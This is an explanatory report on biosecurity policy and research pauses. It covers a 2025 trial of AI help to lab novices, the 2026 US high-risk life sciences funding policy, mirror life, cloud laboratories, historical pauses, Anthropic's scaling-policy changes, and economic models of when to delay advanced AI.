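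*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

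For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours each weekday. Their five tasks stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours before they were randomly assigned to groups, in how to use AI. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

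The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) achieved. A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether AI helps. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

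The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and experts beforehand for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and those forecasts were also too high, at 12 and 27 percent respectively. So few participants finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

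Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, the AI users became less confident in the models, while the people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them. Heavy AI users did no better at cell culture than light users.

Nine of the 153 beginners, or about one in 17, managed the core tasks in eight weeks without a teacher, so the low completion rate does not prove that beginners cannot do this work. However, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock of materials and simplified tasks that they did not have to combine into one project. A malicious beginner would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks without attracting attention.

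### Stronger models and trained users

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by researchers at SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the AI. The models had often given wrong advice. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and the wrong method, while a 2026 model got both right. Lack of manual skill was therefore not the only reason the participants failed, and better models have probably removed part of the problem. But the comparison measures the quality of advice, not how many more beginners would have finished.

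Computer-based tests have found much larger effects than the laboratory trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy about 3.4-fold, from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On a virology test, people with AI scored 27.7 percent and people without it scored 5.1 percent. These tasks leave out the physical work, where most of the trial's participants got stuck.

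Most of the remaining evidence comes from very small studies or assessments of written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists two earlier laboratory studies, one with eight participants and one with ten. The first found no evidence that AI helped, and the second found a trend in AI's favor but was too small to confirm it. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on written plans with AI help and 0.37 with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable.

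Trained people who use AI may pose a greater risk than novices who do. They can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and they already have the manual skills that AI cannot supply. Laboratory trials have mostly tested beginners, so they provide little evidence of how much AI would help a biology graduate.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is an unreliable barrier to misuse, even for beginners. They and their co-authors at SecureBio have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, and they think the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. SecureBio has some reason to stress the danger, but the cell culture result supports their argument. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group taught themselves.

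The skill that laboratory work requires still stops most untrained people, at least within a couple of months. It has always been less of an obstacle for trained people, and no government can make the work harder. Policy has therefore concentrated on government-funded research.

### What the 2025 order stopped

Funding conditions are simple to enforce because scientists have to apply for the money. The May 2025 executive order that also prompted the revision of the DNA screening rules ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it everywhere else until a new policy was in place. NIH paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute.

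The order allowed 120 days for the new policy, but the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out in July 2026, almost 11 months late. It bans federal funding for research on a biological agent that meets two conditions. The research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". In plain terms, the outcomes are:

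- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Earlier rules relied largely on lists of pathogens. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new policy as a move to judging research by its possible consequences.

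Research that only might lead to one of the outcomes can still get money, after a review:

1. The lead scientist states in writing whether the proposal could lead to a listed outcome.
2. If so, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution weigh the risks and benefits.
3. If an agency wants to fund the project, they write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep it from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research.
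4. A single national board, independent of the funding agency, reviews the plan, if possible within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
5. The agency decides. If the work later produces a banned result, the scientist has to stop and report it within 24 hours.

The independent board addresses an old complaint that agencies were judging the risks of research they wanted to fund. Each year, it can also randomly audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work raises no concern. The penalties are severe enough to make the risk of an audit matter. A violation can end an institution's current funding and bar it from federal life sciences money for up to five years. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who lied to get paid.

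The 2025 suspension remains in force and ends only when the board exists and the agencies have issued their own guidance. The policy gives two different deadlines for that guidance. One section allows 120 days, which expired on November 17, 2026, and another allows 180 days, which expire on January 16, 2027.

### What federal money does not reach

Companies and foundations that take no federal money can still do the banned research. The policy "strongly" encourages them to adopt similar checks and warns that refusing may hurt their chances of federal funding later, but this warning doesn't deter those that will never apply. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would take a new law.

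A quarter of American pathogen research has no federal funding, but federal rules still affect some of it. A university that receives any federal life sciences money has to look for risky projects funded from elsewhere and report them to its main federal funder every year. It does not have to stop them, but few universities would want to explain to NIH why they allowed a project that NIH is not permitted to fund.

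Grant conditions can hinder terrorists indirectly, even though terrorists are not bound by them. As in Esvelt's plan for delay, the conditions keep reputable scientists, nearly all of whom need grants, from making and publishing dangerous findings.

### Vague definitions and lost surveillance

Even some scientists who want tighter rules dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, said in an article carried by Huxiu that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gronvall thinks it is meant to scare people away from infectious disease research altogether.

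The policy bans work that poses a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and requires a review for work with a "non-trivial likelihood" of one, but it puts no number on either term. Many ordinary experiments also involve listed outcomes. For example, a laboratory that adapts a human virus to mice to test a vaccine has changed the virus's host range. Whether the ban covers that work then depends on the possible harm to society, which a scientist has to guess before applying. Under a cautious reading of the policy, tuberculosis accounts for about half of the paused projects, even though the disease spreads slowly and is usually curable, and studying drug resistance is central to treating it.

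The government responds that reviewers should weigh any contribution to medicines and vaccines against the risk, and that the policy does not prohibit developing essential countermeasures. That should protect a well-connected team with a clear medical purpose, but it may not help a young researcher who drops an idea because the paperwork looks hopeless. Nobody will count the projects that scientists never proposed. Published examples of permitted and forbidden experiments would help more than another definition.

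Microbiologists also fear losing early warning of outbreaks. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk prohibiting research "to detect, prevent, and treat illness". Collecting and sequencing natural viruses is not gain-of-function research, so the main ban does not cover it. The rules on foreign work are broader and forbid federal funding for any life sciences research in a country of concern, however harmless. If China is on the list, an American agency could not pay a Chinese laboratory to track bird flu. Laboratories in other countries have to show that their oversight is adequate, which may be hardest in poor countries where new diseases often appear.

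The policy allows a faster review, within 30 days, for research that responds to a declared emergency. This is of little use for surveillance, which aims to find an outbreak before anyone declares an emergency.

There is deeper disagreement about experiments that reveal which mutations make a virus more dangerous. Health agencies can use that knowledge to pick out the few natural sequences, among thousands, that deserve attention. Supporters of a ban reply that the same knowledge would guide an attacker, and that an accident during the experiment could start the pandemic it was meant to prevent. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director makes a version of this case, arguing that such work can endanger American lives. The supporters' argument is strongest for the few experiments that could make a virus spread easily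 between people, and weak for slow, treatable diseases. A policy that treated the two differently would block far fewer useful experiments.

### Mirror life

No one has created mirror life yet, so scientists can still stop before there is anything to contain. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form and their DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria, recognize molecules partly by shape, so they might fail to recognize or destroy a mirror bacterium.

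In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that a mirror bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and might spread without natural limits. Some of them had earlier hoped to build mirror cells themselves. The group thought building one was at least a decade away and would take major investment. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to fund the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in the French research agency's magazine CNRS Le journal, reports that the international scientific community then took up the question.

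Most scientists who have considered mirror life agree that creating it is a bad idea. Ireland (2026) takes the title *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* from John Glass, a synthetic biologist who said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" on this. It is much harder to settle where research should stop, because the early steps have good uses. For example, mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The *Science* group wanted to leave research on individual mirror proteins, short pieces of mirror DNA and non-mirror synthetic cells unrestricted. It suggested considering limits on a few enabling technologies, so that anyone trying to make a mirror bacterium would always have several difficult problems left to solve.

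The most disputed step is building a mirror ribosome. Cells make proteins in ribosomes, and a mirror version would let chemists make large mirror proteins far more easily. It would also solve one of the hardest problems in building a mirror cell. Some scientists want research to stop before this step, while others think a ban now would sacrifice useful chemistry to prevent mirror cells that are still far off.

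Where scientists stop determines how much warning the world would get. Suppose a mirror bacterium needs four more advances, and each takes three years. If scientists stop only before the last one, a group that breaks the agreement is three years from success. If they stop before the second, it is nine years away. With these invented numbers, stopping earlier gives six more years of warning but gives up whatever medicine would have come from the second and third advances.

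In 2025, a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms. The July 2026 American policy went further by tying funding to its prohibition. It prohibits only creating mirror organisms, so most work on mirror proteins should be able to continue. Huxiu reported that no government had yet banned the research by law, and that scientists still disagreed about whether a ban at this stage was wise. In October, Kommersant's *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (2026) reported another appeal by scientists not to create mirror bacteria.

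Agreement is easier to reach on mirror bacteria than on gain-of-function research because hardly anyone would have to give up current work. No company sells them, and no laboratory's grants depend on them. Few groups have the skills to make them, and a project this large would be hard to run without colleagues and suppliers noticing. These advantages will shrink as the chemistry becomes routine. American funding rules cannot bind laboratories in China, where one of the leading groups on mirror enzymes works.

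### Laboratories for hire

People can already pay others to do some of the laboratory work that the trial's participants lacked the skill to do, instead of learning to do it themselves. Contract research companies do experiments for customers, and "cloud laboratories" use robots and technicians to carry out instructions that customers send over the internet.

AI could make such services much easier to use. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes early cases in which AI plans the experiments and people do the bench work. If robots did the bench work, a model could learn from each result and plan the next experiment without waiting for anyone. GovAI points out that this would also let experts achieve more, since they could test many more designs.

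A laboratory for hire can be a better control point than a beginner's own laboratory, because the provider knows who is paying, what materials arrive and every operation its machines perform, and it can stop a job halfway. It can also see what a customer does with a DNA sequence, while a DNA supplier sees only the sequence.

A provider could borrow most of its checks from DNA suppliers and cloud computing companies, and ask for proof of biosafety approval before working with pathogens. If an AI agent places the order, the provider would need the name of somebody responsible for it. The federal DNA policy covers purchases of DNA and synthesis machines, so it might not cover a provider that only runs experiments.

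Judging the work itself would be harder, because dangerous and harmless projects use most of the same laboratory operations. A customer could also split a project among several providers, as with rented computing.

The costs should be modest while the industry is small. A university that already has a biosafety committee could get approval once and use it with every provider. Scientists without an institution would have more trouble, though they are among those remote laboratories could help most, because they cannot afford their own equipment. Checks on providers also don't cover customers who buy the robots. The manufacturer would have to check those buyers, as with benchtop DNA synthesizers.

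## What earlier pauses achieved and when delay is worth its cost

Scientists and governments have several times tried to halt a line of research while rules for it were written. Biology has four well-documented cases since 1974. That is too few to prove why some pauses worked better than others, but the differences between them are large.

### Four pauses in biology

| Research | Who stopped what | How long | Rules at the end | Did work continue elsewhere? |
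|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Molecular biologists put off a few kinds of experiment | July 1974 to February 1975, and until June 1976 for some work | NIH guidelines | No breach came to light |
| H5N1 bird flu | 39 researchers stopped work on how it spreads | January 2012 to January 2013, slightly longer with US funding | Special review of US funding | Other countries restarted before the US |
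| Gain-of-function | The US government stopped new funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS research | October 2014 to December 2017 | Expert review before US health funding | Foreign and private funders were free to continue |
| Heritable human genome editing | Scientists asked everyone not to create babies from edited embryos | Since 2015, with no agreed end | National laws, but no worldwide rule | Yes, in China in 2018 |

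In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria, and the other added genes from animal viruses. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria would be dangerous if they escaped. The group asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to write guidelines and called for an international meeting, so everyone could see what would end the pause. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. NIH's guidelines followed in June 1976.

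The guidelines did push some work abroad. In 1978, a Harvard team took its human insulin experiment to a British military laboratory because it could not get the high-containment space that the American rules required. NIH began relaxing the rules soon afterwards because the feared accidents had not happened. The pause may therefore have prevented little harm, but it also had few drawbacks. Congress passed none of the stricter bills it considered in the late 1970s.

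The pause on some H5N1 bird flu research began after the riskiest experiments were over. By late 2011, a Dutch and an American group had each produced a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked the journals considering the papers to leave out the methods. In January 2012, the leaders of both groups and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause to give governments time to discuss the work and scientists time to explain its benefits. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication, the advisory board changed its mind in March, and both papers were out by June. The researchers extended the pause to a year, and the United States introduced a special review for funding such work in February 2013. The pause gave officials time to write rules but did not contain the results that had caused the alarm.

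In 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. The government then stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research while it assessed the risks and benefits. This pause was harder to define. It initially affected 21 projects, but NIH later let ten continue. In 2016, NIH also decided that the pause did not cover bat coronavirus experiments in Wuhan supported by an American grant. When the pause ended, a new panel was set up to review projects, but it examined only a handful in the following years. The government suspended funding again in 2025.

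Calls to hold off on heritable genome editing began in March 2015. Scientists worried about unintended genetic changes that children would pass on, and about acting without public agreement. An international summit that December called it irresponsible to proceed until safety questions were settled and there was "broad societal consensus". The summit did not decide who would judge whether that consensus existed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Chinese investigators found that he had raised the money himself and evaded supervision. A court sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime. In 2019, 18 scientists, including Berg, proposed a worldwide moratorium for a fixed period, and in 2025 three gene-therapy organizations asked for a ten-year one.

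### The 2023 letter

The best-known call for a pause in AI came from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, in March 2023. In an open letter, the institute asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. It described the companies as caught in an "out-of-control race" and said governments should make them stop if they would not do so themselves. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

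No laboratory announced a pause in response to the letter. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but added that his company was not yet training GPT-5. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, doubted that a pause could work without governments. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, within four months of signing. The letter brought the idea of a pause to a wide audience, but it is hard to tell how much it contributed to later laws.

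### Anthropic's promise

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training and releasing more capable models if it did not have the safeguards they required. At first, the only exception was for an "extreme emergency", but a later version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same capability threshold without equivalent ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

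In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. It argues that if one developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported.

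When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said its capability thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available before it ended. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that some of the strictest security measures might be impossible for a company to achieve alone.

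Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the kind of situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

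Critics saw a broken commitment. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. Williams and Freund were less harsh. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. But they argue that stopping work would have sent a much stronger warning than publishing a risk report and carrying on. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

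By autumn the company's position had moved again. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). On November 30, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. He said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act in line with human intentions), and that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to be ruinous, though one day's share price is weak evidence of how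 they would react to a delay of a year.

### Why some pauses produced rules

The first two biological pauses, in 1974 and 2012, depended on small communities. Those who requested them were among the leading researchers in the field and knew most of the others who could do the experiments. By 2018, many laboratories had the tools to edit an embryo, and the scientists calling for restraint had no influence over He Jiankui.

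Funders could enforce the American pauses because a biologist who ignored NIH's guidelines could lose a grant. He Jiankui, however, had found his own funding. The companies that received the 2023 letter also paid for their own model training, and their investors had reason to want it finished quickly. A government has stronger tools than a funder if it chooses to use them, as the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed.

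Berg's group limited disruption by keeping its pause narrow. It left most of molecular biology alone, so few people had a reason to resist. The 2014 pause covered a broader and vaguer category, and NIH had to exempt nearly half of the affected projects. The 2023 letter applied only to the most powerful models, but those were the products the companies competed on.

It also helped if everyone knew what would end the pause. The 1974 and 2014 pauses were to end once a particular body had produced a set of rules. The condition for genome editing was "broad societal consensus", which left nobody with a specific task to finish. The 2023 letter had an end date, but that was not enough. Anthropic's experience suggests that the condition for starting a pause has to be clear as well.

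Control over money looks like the most important of these features, because both attempts without it failed to stop the work. But the features tended to occur together, and the successful pauses also had the advantage that there was hardly any commercial market for recombinant DNA in 1974 or for transmissible bird flu in 2012. AI companies that paused would give up revenue, possibly to a rival abroad, so the biological pauses are only weak evidence that AI companies could pause voluntarily.

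### A rule for another year of delay

Another year of delay is worth having if the risk it removes outweighs the benefits it postpones and the dangers that continue meanwhile. Suppose that going ahead with a technology now has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, and that a year of safety work would reduce this to q. Waiting costs a share b of the benefits because they arrive later. There is also a chance h that some other disaster happens during the year and prevents people from enjoying them. For small b and h, waiting is worthwhile if

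p − q > (b + h) × (1 − q).

The factor 1 − q is there because the benefits arrive only if the technology does not end in catastrophe.

The numbers in the table are invented. The risk starts at 10 percent, and safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk each year. Each year of delay subtracts 1 percent for postponed benefits and 0.5 percent for other dangers.

| Year of delay | Risk before | Risk after | Risk removed (percentage points) | Cost of waiting (percentage points) | Worth it? |
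|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 8% | 2.0 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Second | 8% | 6.4% | 1.6 | 1.40 | Just |
| Third | 6.4% | 5.1% | 1.3 | 1.42 | No |

The best delay here is two years, even though a 6.4 percent risk remains. A third year would reduce the risk further, but not by enough to justify the extra delay.

The result depends heavily on how people use the time. If safety work removed only a twentieth of the risk each year, the first year of waiting would gain 0.5 points and lose about 1.4, so it would be better not to wait at all. If a pause let a less careful developer take the lead, q could be higher than p, and waiting would do harm even if it had no other downside.

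The rule also helps explain why narrow pauses are easier to justify. Few people expect large benefits from a living mirror bacterium, so b is close to zero and even a small reduction in risk is worth a long wait. A pause on all advanced AI would delay medical and economic benefits for billions of people, so it has to remove much more risk to be justified.

Some people argue that h is a reason to hurry, because advanced AI could protect humanity from engineered pandemics. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that faster AI would first speed up biology in general, which would produce dangerous knowledge sooner and leave less time to prepare. If so, slowing AI would lower h for a while. A reader objects that defenders can benefit first if developers release models in stages, as has happened in cybersecurity, but staged release is itself a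 short delay.

### Jones: growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In the first model of his 2023 working paper, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. He stresses that the risk figure is made up.

Society should continue as long as

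value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6. The right side is 10. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so the left side rises. When it reaches 10, they should stop. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, the right side would be 5, which is less than 6, so they should never start.

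How soon they should stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. They should then stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent chance of extinction.

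Jones's second model treats the danger as a one-time risk that society takes when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | Growth rises to 10% a year | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and AI halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger one because they keep their value as people get richer. The case for accepting a high risk therefore depends mainly on whether AI would greatly extend life.

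The models are about whether to go ahead, not when. Jones leaves out safety research and notes that it might be best to wait until the risk can be reduced. Houlden extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. He corrected an error in his code in August 2025, and the new version showed that pausing was best in some cases.

### Bostrom: when to launch

Nick Bostrom takes up the timing directly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average, and that a safe superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching gives people longer lives on average if

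(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting can be better than either choice, because safety research may reduce the risk. Let p be the risk today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m the yearly death rate before launch and n the rate afterwards. The best time to wait is

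t = ln[p × (m + r) / (m − n)] / r years,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom sets m at 1/40 and n at 1/1,400. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and an initial risk of 50 percent gives a wait of 9.4 years. Other combinations come from the online version of the paper.

| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
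|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon finished, and often zero when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

The formula is a version of the rule for another year of delay. Waiting stops being worthwhile roughly when the risk that a year of research removes equals the share of people who would die that year and miss the launch. Bostrom's assumption about m is therefore crucial. A constant death rate of 1 in 40 means 2.5 percent of people die each year, but the 170,000 deaths a day he cites amount to only about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year, because most people are fairly young.

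If the initial risk is 20 percent and research removes 10 percent of it each year, using a death rate of 0.75 percent in the formula extends the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The true figure would be a little lower, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise. But the short waits in that part of the table seem to come largely from a simplification.

Counting future generations makes an even bigger difference, because ordinary deaths then matter less than anything that could end civilization. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against other dangers that could end civilization. If those other dangers amounted to 0.1 percent a year, an invented figure, the same formula without the death rate after launch would give a wait of about 29 years. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile from this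 perspective. He leaves this perspective out of the new paper and says that his results do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Other assumptions have smaller effects. In the 8-month case, valuing each future year 3 percent less than the one before raises the best wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, there is no reason to wait. Adding typical caution about risking one's life then raises the best wait to 1.1 years. The old and the ill would generally gain from an earlier launch, while the young and healthy would lose less by waiting.

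Olle Häggström objects to the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead!*, he argues that most people would not accept a substantial chance of extinction in return for a very long life, and that many care about generations not yet born. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's calculations can show what would lengthen people's lives on average, but not whether a company or government has the right to take that risk for them.

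### Pausing early or late

The simple formula assumes that safety research makes steady progress. Bostrom thinks progress would be much faster once researchers have the finished system and can test it, then slow as they solved the easier problems. In most versions of his model with this pattern, the best plan includes a pause of a few months to a few years between building the system and using it widely. In many of them, it is also best to build the system sooner.

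This advice works only if a late pause is still possible. A finished system would be the most tempting thing to steal. A developer might also find it hard to leave a valuable product unused while competitors catch up. Governments that wanted to pause late would have to start tracking chips and protecting model weights well beforehand.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programs. A temporary ban could become permanent, and enforcing it could require a dangerous amount of government power. These risks are plausible, but he does not estimate how likely they are, so they cannot simply be added to the formula.

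Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive compared with the other kinds he considers. It needs no new authority, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. It therefore cannot last long, since he estimates that current leads are only a few months. Anthropic's delay of six weeks or more is about as long as such a lead would allow. A longer pause would need competitors to stop too, either by agreement or because a government made them.
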